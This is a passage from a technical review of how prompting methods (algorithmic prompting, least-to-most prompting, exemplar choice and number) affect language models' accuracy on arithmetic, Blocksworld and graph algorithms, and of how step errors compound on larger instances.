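The researchers tested this with small transformers that had to infer from exemplars whether to add, subtract or multiply modulo 17. The exemplar (0, 0) → 0 fits all three operations. With eight exemplars, the average error was 45% when about a quarter of them distinguished the operations and 6% when all of them did. The researchers found a similar gap in Qwen3-235B, a large open model, on a task that pairs countries with sports. With eight ambiguous exemplars, its accuracy was 20%, no better than the 27% with two. With exemplars that pointed to one rule, accuracy rose from 42% with two to 60% with eight. The arithmetic experiment is the cleaner test because the sports task depends on the researchers' judgement of which pairs are ambiguous.

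### Algorithmic prompting

Zhou and colleagues tried to remove the ambiguity by putting more of the rule into each exemplar, a method they call algorithmic prompting. In condensed form, their procedure handles 182 + 376 like this:

```
digits left          total             digit to write      carry
[1,8,2]  [3,7,6]     2 + 6 + 0 = 8     8 mod 10 = 8        (8 - 8)/10 = 0
[1,8]    [3,7]       8 + 7 + 0 = 15    15 mod 10 = 5       (15 - 5)/10 = 1
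[1]      [3]         1 + 3 + 1 = 5     5 mod 10 = 5        (5 - 5)/10 = 0
[]       []          no digits left and no carry, so the answer is [5,5,8]
```

The full prompt first states the procedure in words, splits both numbers into lists of digits and counts the digits. For each column, it adds the last digit from each list to the incoming carry. The digit to write is the remainder when the total is divided by 10 (the "mod" in the sketch). The next carry is the total minus that digit, divided by 10. The prompt shows both calculations for every column, even when the carry is zero. It also states when to stop and what to do with a leftover carry, as in 9980 + 29.

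Writing the carry as a calculation excludes the multiple-of-5 rule. Under that rule a total of 5 would carry, but (5 − 5)/10 is 0. A model that can do this calculation no longer has to infer when to carry. In a later summary of the work, *Teaching language models to reason algorithmically*, Zhou and Sedghi (2023) single out these explicit equations as what helped the model interpret the prompt correctly.

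With shrinking lists, the model doesn't have to find each digit by its position. In an ordinary trace, it might have to find the twelfth digit from the right in a 19-digit number. Zhou and colleagues considered this an unusual operation for a language model, and one that changes from column to column. If the model copies the unprocessed digits to each new line, the digit it needs is always the last one in the list.

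They tested the method on code-davinci-002, an OpenAI Codex model with an 8,000-token context. The addition prompt had three worked examples with answers of up to 5 digits, and the 2,000 test sums had answers of up to 19. They wrote similar prompts for three other tasks. The table gives accuracy at the longest length that fit in the context, or at 20 bits for parity.

| Task | Exemplars | Longest exemplar | Test length | Algorithmic prompt | Best available baseline |
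|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3 | 5 digits | 19 digits | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| Subtraction | 6 (2 of them additions) | 5 digits | 14 digits | 65.6% | 16.7% |
| Multiplication | 2 | 6 digits | 7 digits | 79.7% | 5.5% |
| Parity | 2 | 8 bits | 20 bits | 95.0% | 50.0% |

With about 100 instances per length, the margins are roughly ±6 to ±10 points, so sampling error can't account for these gaps. But the baselines were weak. The best baseline for addition and subtraction was a prompt that gave answers without working. For multiplication, the best was a chain of thought that a model had generated in response to "let's think step by step". The parity baseline was no more accurate than guessing. The table therefore compares a carefully engineered prompt with prompts that had received much less work. The multiplication test also included only problems with at least one factor below 1,000, and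 the prompt left the model to compute products such as 8 × 367 in one step.

The extra length of the algorithmic prompt doesn't explain its advantage. On mixed addition and subtraction, Zhou and colleagues added answer-only exemplars to a prompt until it had the same number of tokens, and accuracy did not improve.

Most of the remaining addition errors did not come from misapplying the rule. The model computed every column total correctly and got 99.8% of carries right. Its most common error was miscopying the unprocessed digits of the second number, which it did in 54% of the wrong answers. Errors also tended to start in the early columns, where the lists are longest. Copying the lists let the model avoid one difficult operation but introduced another source of error.

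### Which parts of the prompt the model uses

Zhou and colleagues removed or changed details of the prompt one at a time to see which mattered. The most extreme version was a bare scratchpad in the format of Nye and colleagues, which shows the remaining digits, the answer so far and the carry, but not how the carry is calculated. This prompt, which contained three worked additions, failed almost completely. Nye and colleagues had used the format to fine-tune a model on 100,000 additions. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the bare scratchpad is rigid enough to steer the model away from sums it has memorised, but not clear enough to teach it the procedure. Adding the calculation to each line of the scratchpad raised accuracy considerably. Accuracy fell when they left the carry equation out of the full prompt, and also when they made the model look up digits by position.

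In another test, the exemplars contained errors. For example, in the ones column of 128 + 367, the line 8 + 7 + 0 = 15 was changed to 8 + 6 + 0 = 15, while the column total and the final answer stayed correct. Accuracy fell slightly when only some columns had such errors, and to nearly zero when every column had one.

The near-zero result is strong evidence that the model used the content of the written steps. If it had only imitated the layout and added the numbers from memory, the errors in the steps would have done little harm, because every exemplar still ended in the right answer. Zhou and colleagues contrast this with Min and colleagues (2022), who found that models did almost as well on many language tasks when the exemplars had wrong labels as when they had correct ones. Zhou and colleagues also found that whenever the model's final answer to an addition was correct, all its intermediate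 steps were too.

The error test doesn't prove that the model followed the faulty procedure exactly. A model that did so would write a wrong digit in each line and still give the right total. The fall in accuracy suggests that the model instead added the wrong digits it had written, or that the false equations interfered with its calculation, and accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations. It is also unclear why scattered errors had so little effect. The model may have inferred the rule from the correct lines, or its existing knowledge of addition may have outweighed the faulty lines.

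A test by Zhou and colleagues suggests that models rely partly on existing knowledge when they follow worked examples. Accuracy fell slightly when the researchers reduced the prompt to symbols and a few keywords, such as "Len" for the length of a list. It fell further when they replaced the keywords with meaningless strings, and sharply when they used misleading ones, such as "Min" in place of "Max". The exemplars still showed what each keyword did, so these replacements would not have affected a model that relied only on the exemplars.

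More recent evidence suggests that the carries a model writes down affect what it does next. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied addition at three stages in the training of Olmo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Dalton blocked the model's access to individual statements in its own chain of thought and measured how much its later predictions changed. After the last stage, which used reinforcement learning, blocking statements about carries changed those predictions more than blocking randomly chosen statements. But the model from the previous stage was similarly sensitive to carries without a comparable gain in accuracy, so relying on written steps is not enough to make the answers right.

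### What algorithmic prompts cost

Both the prompt and the model's output are long in this approach. Every column of a sum takes several short sentences, and the addition prompt nearly filled the 8,000-token context at 19 digits. Multiplication reached the limit at 7 digits. Larger context windows have since relaxed this limit. Zhou and colleagues partly worked around it by discarding all but the last completed line and restarting the model from there, which was possible because each line contains everything needed to continue. This let the model finish many problems that it had left incomplete.

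The prompts also take manual work. Subtraction, for instance, needs a different procedure from addition, because you can't work out the digits of 43 − 250 until you know which number is larger. The procedure takes about twice as many steps as addition, and the best prompt needed examples with every combination of positive and negative numbers. Some details suit a particular model, such as separating digits with commas, which worked better than spaces for Codex. Someone who can describe an algorithm this precisely could usually write a program for it instead. Zhou and colleagues did without a calculator because, in their view, some skills are too flexible to hand over to one.

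Another problem appears when the algorithm is only part of a task. Zhou and colleagues took 108 addition-only problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and wrote out the addition algorithm in two of the eight exemplars. A flag after the test question indicated whether the model should use the algorithm. When the model used it, it became much worse at reasoning about the word problem itself, an effect Zhou and colleagues call interference. The same prompt did almost no harm when the flag indicated that the model should add directly. Having the model outline its solution before starting reduced the interference but did not remove it.

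Splitting the work between two copies of the model helped more. One copy reasoned about the problem and sent each addition to the other, which had the algorithmic prompt. On 50 problems with larger numbers, this raised overall accuracy from 27.4% to 55.8%, and the accuracy of the additions from 61.9% to 98.4%. The share of problems that the model set up correctly fell from 70.6% to 57.7%, which Zhou and colleagues take as a sign that some interference remained. With 50 problems, the margin of error on that difference is about ±19 points if the two scores are treated as independent, so the fall could be due to chance, but the gain in overall accuracy is too large to be.

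### Least-to-most prompting

A prompt can also specify more of a procedure by showing how a large problem reduces to smaller ones. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), a different team at Google, developed a two-stage method in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The model first follows exemplars to break the problem into a list of subproblems. It then solves them in order, and each new prompt includes the answers so far.

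One of their tasks is to join the last letters of a list of words, so that "think, machine, learning" gives "keg". Both prompts they compared used a two-word list and a three-word list as exemplars. For the three-word list, the chain-of-thought exemplar finds k, e and g and joins them all at once, while the least-to-most exemplar starts with "ke", the answer for "think, machine", and adds the g. Accuracy on longer lists, with 500 lists at each length, was as follows:

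| Words in the list | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| 6 | 69.2% | 88.4% |
| 8 | 50.2% | 83.0% |
| 10 | 39.8% | 76.4% |
| 12 | 31.8% | 74.0% |

Least-to-most prompting was more accurate than chain of thought at every list length and more consistent across lengths. Its accuracy fell 20 points between 4 and 12 words, while that of chain of thought fell 52. The exemplars explain much of this difference. For a 12-word list, the chain-of-thought format requires the model to join twelve letters in one operation, which the exemplars never show. In the least-to-most format, every step adds one letter to an existing string, however long the list is. Using eight exemplars instead of two raised chain-of-thought accuracy at 12 words only to 38.4%. Most least-to-most errors were mistakes in joining letters, such as dropping one.

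The difference was much larger on SCAN, a benchmark in which the model translates commands into sequences of actions. For example, "look thrice after jump" becomes JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK. The test commands in SCAN's length split need longer action sequences than any in the training set, and ordinary neural networks trained on that set do badly. With code-davinci-002, chain-of-thought prompting scored 16.2% on this split, while least-to-most prompting scored 99.7% on it and at least 99% on every other split.

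The chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompts contained the same 14 exemplars of how to translate commands, which the researchers chose to cover all of SCAN's vocabulary and grammar. The least-to-most method added eight that showed how to break a command down. For instance, "look around right thrice" becomes "look right", then "look around right", then the full phrase. The often-quoted figure of 14 exemplars excludes these eight. The chain-of-thought prompt already covered the whole language, so the missing information was how to build a long command from short ones, and a person who knew the grammar supplied it. Least-to-most prompting also beat chain of thought on two other versions of GPT-3, but with lower scores of 76.0% and 60.7%.

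Decomposition helps less when there is no fixed way to do it. On GSM8K, least-to-most prompting scored 62.4% and chain of thought 60.9%. The gain was larger on problems that needed at least five steps, from 39.1% to 45.2%. When Zhou, Schärli and colleagues gave the model a good decomposition written by hand, it could solve almost every problem it had previously failed. Finding the decomposition was the hard part, and exemplars that showed how to decompose one kind of problem did not transfer well to others.

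Even when a task is broken into steps, the model must be able to do each one. Tong and colleagues extend their error bound to multi-step plans by adding up the errors of the steps, so a single unreliable step can spoil the result. They tested this on seven-digit addition with Llama3.2-3B, a small open model. A plan built from operations the model had practised, such as six-digit addition and multiplying by 10, gave stable predictions from step to step. A plan that relied on seven-digit additions, which the model could not do reliably, gave worse results than asking for the answer directly.

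### How much of the shortfall comes from the prompt

In both sets of experiments, the weights stayed the same and only the prompts changed. A model that scored 9.5% on 19-digit addition with one prompt and 90.5% with another already had much of the necessary ability. Few-shot prompting therefore falls short on algorithmic tasks partly because prompts leave the procedure unclear. Comparisons with fine-tuning that rely on such prompts, as the one in CLRS-Text may, could make prompting look worse than it is. But neither team also fine-tuned its model on the same task, so the results don't show whether a better prompt would close the gap with fine-tuning.

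A clear prompt can still fail as problems get larger. Zhou, Nova and colleagues also tried a prompt that stated the rules of addition in full but gave no worked example, and accuracy fell as the numbers grew. In Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle, procedures given in prompts have generally not worked on larger problems.

In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models two starting numbers and an arithmetic procedure in which every line names its operation and inputs, such as "S5 = S4 / S2". Average accuracy fell from 63% for 5-step procedures to 20% for 95-step procedures. The average includes some small models that did poorly at every length, but several larger ones lost more than 55 percentage points. Since the procedures left nothing to infer, these failures must come from carrying out the steps or reporting the result.

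## How the choice and number of exemplars change accuracy

Changing which problems serve as exemplars, or how many the prompt contains, can improve the accuracy of few-shot chain-of-thought prompting, as can rewriting the steps inside each exemplar. However, adding exemplars doesn't always raise accuracy.

### A ladder of Blocksworld prompts

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness*, tested how closely exemplars have to match the problem a model is asked to solve. They used Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges blocks on a table. The hand holds one block at a time and can only pick up a block that has nothing on top of it. The 261 problems in their main comparison were of a simple kind called table-to-stack, where every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack in a given order. Here is a three-block example:

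```
start    A, B and C are on the table
goal     A on B, B on C
plan     pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B
```

The goal in this example lists the blocks from top to bottom, but the plan has to stack them from the bottom up. A model that copied the goal's order would put A on B first and then be unable to pick up B. Building a stack of n blocks takes n − 1 placements of two actions each, so three blocks need 4 actions and twenty need 38.

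The researchers wrote a series of prompts, from very general to very narrow.

| Prompt | What it contains | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot chain of thought | No exemplars, only an instruction to think step by step | Any problem |
| Progression proof | Plans annotated with the state before each action, why the action is allowed, and the state after it | Any planning problem written in PDDL, a standard formal language for planning |
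| Universal algorithm | Exemplars that put every block on the table and then build the goal from the bottom up | Any Blocksworld problem |
| Stacking | Exemplars that build one stack from blocks already on the table | Table-to-stack problems |
| Lexicographic stacking | The same, with the blocks always in one fixed order | Table-to-stack problems with that order |

GPT-4 solved 10 of the 261 problems (3.8%) when given no exemplars and no request to reason. It solved 59.3% with the stacking prompt, a short prompt that was the narrowest in the paper's results table. The exemplars in that prompt built stacks of two and three blocks, while most of the test problems were larger, with up to 20 blocks.

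The 59.3% is an average over stacks of very different heights, and accuracy varied widely among them. Stechly and colleagues found that the improvement shrank quickly once the goal stack was taller than the stacks in the exemplars. *Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) also reports fewer successes as Blocksworld problems grew from 8 to 20 blocks, though its prompts included many more exemplars.

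### Whether only narrow prompts work

Stechly and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompts help meaningfully only when they are highly specific to the problem class. They took this as a sign that models do not learn general procedures from demonstrations. The results for the two best-specified prompts in their table fit that conclusion less well than they suggest.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
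|---|---|---|
| Universal algorithm | 51.3% | 37.1% |
| Stacking | 59.3% | 24.5% |

With the universal algorithm prompt, which covers every Blocksworld problem, GPT-4 reached most of the score it got with the narrower stacking prompt, falling 8 points short. If the two scores are treated as independent, the margin of error on that difference is about ±8.5 points, so the stacking prompt may have had no real advantage. Claude 3 Opus scored 12.6 points higher with the universal algorithm prompt, with a margin of about ±8. Each model answered the same 261 problems under both prompts, so comparing the results problem by problem would give a more precise answer.

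Whether the exemplars show how to choose the next action seems to matter more than narrowness. The universal and stacking prompts both show this, but the progression proof explains only why each action in a finished plan is legal, not why the planner picked it over the other legal actions. One would expect a poor result with this prompt if models can only follow the parts of a procedure that a prompt specifies.

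The universal prompt's score is still weaker evidence for general learning than it looks. Every test problem started with all the blocks on the table, so none required the first half of the procedure, taking stacks apart. GPT-4's 51.3% shows that it could often carry out the second half, building stacks. The prompt also had an advantage unrelated to its generality. Its exemplars built stacks of three and four blocks, showing five placements in total, while the stacking prompt's exemplars built stacks of two and three, showing three placements. Claude's better result with the universal prompt could come from the more general procedure, the taller stacks or the extra placements.

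### Why addition turned out differently

Algorithmic prompting, described in the previous section, reached 90.5% on 19-digit sums with exemplars whose answers had at most five digits. A 19-digit sum repeats its basic step about as many times as a 20-block stack, which needs 19 placements. There are two possible explanations for why the model did so much better on addition. Models may be able to follow any procedure that a prompt spells out in full, in which case the Blocksworld prompts left something out. Or they may need test problems that closely resemble the exemplars, and long sums may resemble short sums more than tall stacks resemble short stacks.

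The two experiments differ in too many ways to settle this. For one, the information needed for each basic step is harder to find in Blocksworld. In the addition prompt, the digits to add are always the last ones in two lists. To continue a stack, the model must find the goal condition that names the block now on top, and a 20-block goal has 19 conditions. Unless the problem lists them in a convenient order, the search gets harder as the stack gets taller.

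The traces differ as well. The addition trace recopies all the unprocessed digits on every line. A Blocksworld trace built in the same way would restate the stack so far and the remaining goal conditions after each placement. The addition exemplars also repeated the basic step more times, with 11 columns in total. Finally, Zhou, Nova and colleagues used Codex, which OpenAI had trained to complete code, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were chat models.

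An experiment to decide between the explanations would give one model both tasks, with the same number of basic steps in the exemplars and in the tests. Each task would have a sparse trace and a full one. In Blocksworld, the experiment would also test the universal and stacking prompts on both table-to-stack problems and problems that start with stacked blocks. If missing detail is the cause, full traces should keep accuracy high on tall stacks, even when the universal prompt is used, for both kinds of problem. If models need close resemblance, accuracy should drop whenever the starting arrangement differs from the exemplars, even with full traces and no more actions. With 400 problems in each condition, the margin of error on a difference in accuracy would be at most about ±7 percentage points.

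### Exemplars that resemble the problem

With each prompt, Stechly and colleagues used the same exemplars for every problem. Zhao, Sedghi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Planning with Action Sequence Similarity*, chose exemplars separately for each problem from a large pool. Each exemplar paired a problem with a finished plan and contained no chain of thought.

In Blocksworld, picking the exemplars whose descriptions share the most words with the new problem did worse than picking at random. The researchers illustrate why with a pile of 100 blocks that has b1 at the top and b100 at the bottom. "Put b1 on the table" and "put b100 on the table" differ by one word, but the first takes a single move and the second requires taking the whole pile apart. An exemplar with nearly the same wording can therefore show the wrong kind of plan.

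Picking exemplars with similar plans worked much better. Zhao and colleagues reduced each plan to its sequence of actions, ignoring which blocks the actions applied to. They scored the similarity of two plans as L²/(m × n), where m and n are the numbers of actions in each plan and L is the length of the longest unbroken run of actions they share. The score is 1 for identical sequences and 0 for sequences with no actions in common.

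In practice, the correct plan for a new problem isn't known in advance, so the model drafts one using random exemplars, and the method ranks the pool by similarity to that draft. It then clusters the best candidates and takes only a few from each cluster to avoid near-duplicates. With Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, this beat random selection by 16.3 points on Blocksworld problems with 3 to 7 blocks. On problems with 8 to 20 blocks, the gain was 23.3 points, although the exemplars came from simpler problems. Across tasks, the method needed 27.3% fewer exemplars on average.

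The formula partly favors exemplars with plans of similar length, because L can't exceed the length of the shorter plan, so the similarity can't exceed the shorter length divided by the longer. For a 20-block table-to-stack problem with 38 actions, a 3-block exemplar with 4 actions scores at most 4/38, or 0.11, while a 10-block exemplar with 18 actions can reach 18/38, or 0.47. Some of the benefit may therefore come from showing the model longer plans for longer problems rather than from similar strategy.

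Other researchers assume that matching the exemplars' length to the problem's helps. *Interpretable Contrastive Monte Carlo Tree Search Reasoning* (2024) uses a Blocksworld benchmark with an easy and a hard setting. In the easy setting, a problem that needs at least four steps comes with exemplars that also need four. In the hard setting, the exemplars come from the whole data set, so the same problem might come with exemplars of 2 or 12 steps. The two settings also draw on different pools of exemplars, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of length. A clean test would change only the exemplars' length and keep the test problems, the number of exemplars and the strategy the same.

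If longer exemplars turn out to help, it would be because they bring longer problems within the range of lengths shown in the prompt, as when a 20-block problem is given 20-block exemplars. The model would be no better at length generalization. Using longer exemplars may be sensible when a program can generate them, but it uses up context and only works up to the length of the longest exemplar that fits.

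### What happens as the number of exemplars grows

A correct exemplar can rule out wrong procedures but never the right one, so an ideal learner should become more accurate, on average, as it sees more exemplars. Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, measured how far language models depart from this ideal.

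In each of the researchers' 120 tasks, the model saw up to eight pairs of input and output from a hidden short program and had to predict the output for a new input. The programs ran on a minimal computer that has five instructions and works on a tape of bits. Because the computer is so simple, the researchers could run every program up to a set length and calculate what an ideal Bayesian learner that initially favoured short programs would predict after each exemplar.

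| | Ideal learner | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98% after four exemplars, 100% after five | 62% on average after eight |
| Wrong answers that became right | 406 | 13,702 |
| Right answers that became wrong | 46 | 6,545 |
| Gains for each loss | About 9 | About 2 |

The counts for language models come from 98 runs, so only the ratios can be compared between columns. Even an ideal learner sometimes loses a right answer, because after one or two exemplars a wrong program can still look more probable than the true one. All 46 of its losses came at the first or second exemplar, and it recovered every one. But in 24% of the cases where a language model had solved a task at some point, it was wrong again with all eight exemplars.

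More accurate models were no less prone to these losses. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, seemed to make them more common. Losses rose from 9 to 39 in Ministral-3-14B and from 35 to 60 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but this evidence comes from only two model families.

The extra exemplars may not have misled the models in all 6,545 cases. When Ozelim and Zenil ran copies of one model on different systems or at different numerical precision, the copies often solved different tasks. Evidently, any small change could flip some answers. To separate this instability from a harmful effect of the exemplars, one would need to change the prompt in some irrelevant way and count how many answers flip.

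The errors suggest that exemplars can mislead models by giving them outputs to copy. Across all numbers of exemplars, 41% of wrong answers were exact copies of an output in the prompt, and with eight exemplars the share was 70%. Models copied the most recent output more often than the others. Each added exemplar provides another answer to copy, and for a long sum or a tall stack the correct answer will almost never be among them. These exemplars had no traces. Traces might discourage copying, since the model has to work through the new problem before answering, but the experiment doesn't test that.

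Yin and Wang (2025), in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, used exemplars with steps and found that accuracy was sometimes highest with a single exemplar. They trained small transformers on chains of simple rules, such as B = A + 1 and C = B + 2. The training texts contained only short pieces of a chain, mixed with irrelevant letters. At test time, the models had to work through the whole chain in order.

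Without exemplars, the models could calculate the next value when given the correct steps so far, but they almost never selected the right letters. One exemplar showed them the order, and accuracy on the whole chain rose sharply. Further exemplars added no new information, and accuracy fell in some settings, such as when the test chain had 8 letters and the training pieces had at most 3. It did not fall when test chains were about as long as the training pieces.

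Yin and Wang attribute the decline to the prompt becoming less like the training data with each added exemplar, because every exemplar contains a full chain and the training data contained none. The decline does not occur on shorter chains, which supports this explanation. The effect may be weaker or absent in large pretrained models, which are trained on far more varied text. Still, the result shows that the best number of exemplars can depend on instance size, so a number chosen on short problems may be wrong for long ones.

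Repeating exemplars is no substitute for adding new ones. In the artificial-language experiments of Ghosh and colleagues, prompted models did worse when strings were repeated, while fine-tuned models benefited from many passes through their training strings. A repeated exemplar takes up context but rules out only the procedures that the first copy already ruled out.

*Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* reports, from manual inspection of Blocksworld outputs, that one-exemplar prompts needed particularly careful wording, while prompts with several or many exemplars were more robust. This is a good reason to use more than one exemplar. An awkward detail in one probably matters less when there are others.

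Training on very few examples can fail in a similar way. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) trains a model to solve Blocksworld problems by writing out its computation. The model made no errors until the researchers reduced the training set to 100 problems. With 5 problems, it solved few of the larger test problems, but with 30 it still had a higher success rate than earlier studies reported for much larger pretrained reasoning models. That comparison is across different studies, and the method structures the model's context in a special way, so the result doesn't show what ordinary fine-tuning on 30 traces would achieve. But 30 traces of small problems would fit in a modern prompt, so an experimenter could test prompting and training on the same set.

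### Order and vocabulary

The order of the exemplars makes no difference to an ideal learner, and it made little difference in Ozelim and Zenil's experiment. When they shuffled the exemplars for five models, the distance between the models' predictions and the ideal learner's changed by at most 0.017 bits. This is compatible with the models' tendency to copy the latest output, because shuffling can change which wrong answer a model copies without making it wrong more often.

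Exemplar order can matter more on yes/no tasks. Wei and colleagues shuffled their chain-of-thought exemplars and found small effects on most tasks, but a large one on the coin-flip version of parity. They suspected that several exemplars in a row with the same answer bias a model towards that answer. Alternating odd and even exemplars, or averaging over several orders, is a simple precaution in a parity experiment.

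The symbols in the exemplars can matter as much as the procedure. Ghosh and colleagues found that changing the symbols affected prompting more than changing the grammar did, at least with Qwen-2.5-7B. Fine-tuning was much less sensitive to the symbols, presumably because training can teach a model what an unfamiliar token does.

Models don't always treat even common symbols as interchangeable. Ozelim and Zenil paired each task with a copy in which every 0 became a 1 and every 1 became a 0. A model that had inferred a rule from one version should give the same answer with the bits swapped on the other, but the median model did so only 52% of the time. An unusual notation could therefore widen the gap between prompting and fine-tuning, even with the same algorithm and instance sizes. It makes sense to use familiar symbols in a prompt's trace format where possible, and to test more than one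 notation before concluding that a model can't follow the procedure.

### Which tasks benefit from chain of thought

Exemplars can change a model's accuracy a great deal, but they seldom change which tasks benefit from written reasoning. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared answers with and without a chain of thought for 14 models on 20 data sets. Without exemplars, a chain of thought raised average accuracy from 22.6% to 50.2% on mathematical tasks and from 45.2% to 56.1% on symbolic ones. It made almost no difference on commonsense questions (74.8% and 75.7%).

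They then repeated the comparison on the data sets that had exemplars, including them in both prompts. Mostly the same data sets benefited, usually by a similar amount, though the amount changed more on symbolic tasks. Only one data set benefited with exemplars but not without them. Its task is to assign people to jobs, and the last step towards the answer is complicated to describe but easy to follow in a worked example. This resembles the Blocksworld result, where exemplars helped by showing the model how to do something it had not worked out from the problem description.

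The study by Sprague and colleagues provides little evidence about algorithmic tasks in particular. Both symbolic data sets with exemplars were tests of logical deduction. They used no exemplars for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes algorithmic tasks such as sorting words. Their averages also don't separate problems by size, so they wouldn't show whether a set of exemplars helped on short instances but not on long ones.

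## How single-step errors add up on larger instances

A model that gets nearly every step right can still fail most long problems, because one wrong step often makes the final answer wrong. How steeply accuracy falls with instance size depends on how many steps the procedure takes and whether errors are independent or clustered.

### The independent-error model

In the simplest model, each step is correct with probability p, independently of the others, and one wrong step makes the final answer wrong. A run of T steps then succeeds with probability p^T. Long addition takes one step per column. Schoolbook multiplication takes one single-digit product for each pair of digits, one from each number, not counting the additions that follow.

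| Task | Steps | Accuracy at p = 0.99 | Accuracy at p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-digit addition | 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 20-digit addition | 20 | 82% | 98% |
| 10-digit multiplication | 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 20-digit multiplication | 400 | 2% | 67% |

At a step accuracy of p = 0.99, going from 10 to 20 digits lowers overall accuracy by less than 10 percentage points in addition and by about 35 in multiplication. A model that is equally reliable at each step of both tasks can therefore look consistent across sizes in addition but inconsistent in multiplication.

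If prompting had a step accuracy of 99% and fine-tuning had 99.9%, as in the last two columns, fine-tuning would lead by 9 points on 10-step problems and by 65 points on 400-step problems. At 4,000 steps, fine-tuning's accuracy would be only 2%, so the gap would almost close. The gap can therefore widen and then shrink as problems get longer, even if neither method's step accuracy changes.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that accuracy falls to a chosen level s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is the accuracy of a single step. Accuracy reaches one half at about 69 steps when p is 0.99 and at about 693 steps when p is 0.999. When p is close to 1, cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the achievable run about ten times longer, so an improvement that barely changes accuracy on short problems can determine whether a model solves long ones.

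One objection to assuming the same error rate for every token is that language models write long, correct texts, which would be almost impossible if each token had a 1% chance of ruining the whole text. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes two error rates. A few key tokens carry most of the risk, and the rest become nearly certain to be correct as context builds up. In this model, accuracy falls slowly because the number of key tokens is assumed to grow more slowly than the text. That assumption fits prose better than arithmetic. Every column of a sum has a digit that must be right, so the number of key tokens in an addition trace grows in proportion to the length of the numbers.

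*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) treats p^T only as a baseline. A model may recover from an error, and if errors depend on one another, true accuracy can be well above or below p^T.

### Errors side by side and errors in sequence

Dziri and colleagues prove two results about how errors accumulate. The first covers steps that don't depend on one another. To multiply a long number by an n-digit number, one works out n partial products and adds them up. Suppose the model adds perfectly and gets each partial product wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. Suppose also that when some partial products are wrong, the total comes out right anyway with probability less than c. The chance of a correct answer is then less than

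(1 − ε)^n + c × (1 − (1 − ε)^n).

The first term is p^T again, and the second covers correct totals reached despite an error. For multiplication, c shrinks exponentially as n grows, so accuracy tends to zero.

In the second result, each step works on the output of the previous one. Here c is the highest chance that a step starting from a wrong value arrives at the right one. If s(n) is the chance of being right after n steps, then

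s(n) ≤ (1 − ε) × s(n − 1) + c × (1 − s(n − 1)).

As n grows, this bound approaches c/(c + ε). In parity, a second error undoes the first, so c equals ε and the limit is one half, which is chance accuracy. With a 1% error rate and 100 bits, the final answer is right 57% of the time, although the whole trace is right only 37% of the time. A running sum can take many values, and a wrong one rarely becomes right by accident, so c and the limit are both close to zero. Dziri and colleagues argue that wrong values rarely become right by accident in their own tasks either.

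The proofs don't rely on anything specific to transformers, and apply equally to a person who calculates by hand, makes mistakes at a fixed rate and never checks the work. Whether they apply to a given model depends on their assumptions, and the one about recovery is the most open to doubt. If a model corrected a quarter of its outstanding errors at each new step, c would be about 0.25. With a 1% error rate, the limit would then be 96%, and the theorem would no longer predict failure.

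Dziri and colleagues also looked for error accumulation in real traces by comparing every written value with the correct one. They distinguished local errors, where the model miscalculates from correct inputs, from propagation errors, where it calculates correctly from wrong inputs. As the theory predicts, the share of values with a fully correct history fell from near 100% towards zero deeper in the computation, and propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones.

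But the model sometimes reached the correct answer after a wrong trace. When it multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a size missing from the training data, 82.3% of its correct final answers followed a trace with at least one error. Accuracy on final answers can therefore be higher than the share of traces without errors. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised many products during pretraining.

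### Predicted and measured accuracy on graphs

Testing the p^T prediction requires step accuracy and whole-run accuracy for the same model on the same problems. Podstawski reports both for six graph algorithms and two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. At each step, the model reads the graph and the algorithm's current state and writes one action, such as which neighbours to add to the queue. A program carries out the action and writes the next state, so the model doesn't have to copy anything from one step to the next.

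Without fine-tuning or worked examples, the models completed no runs, even when the prompt asked for a short rationale before each action. Podstawski then trained a separate adapter (a small set of added weights) for each model and algorithm on about 22,000 steps from 900 graphs. The 150 test graphs had 20 to 30 nodes, like the training graphs, and an average run took about 25 steps.

The table compares whole-run accuracy with p^T, where p is the measured step accuracy and T is the average run length. Colouring gives each node a different colour from its neighbours. Borůvka's algorithm solves the same problem as Prim's.

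| Algorithm | Llama: step accuracy / p^T / whole runs | Qwen: step accuracy / p^T / whole runs |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.9% / 97% / 97% | 97.0% / 46% / 95% |
| Depth-first search | 99.8% / 96% / 96% | 97.0% / 46% / 94% |
| Colouring | 98.8% / 73% / 80% | 99.2% / 82% / 86% |
| Borůvka | 92.7% / 16% / 21% | 92.9% / 17% / 25% |
| Prim | 93.9% / 21% / 41% | 87.7% / 4% / 15% |
| Dijkstra | 83.5% / 1% / 13% | 86.7% / 3% / 17% |

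The formula predicts Llama's accuracy on the two searches almost exactly, and its prediction for Llama on Borůvka is within sampling error. It also captures the broad pattern that a difference of a few percentage points in step accuracy separates reliable search from unreliable work on weighted graphs. Its clear errors are all underestimates of accuracy, and the largest are on Qwen's searches.

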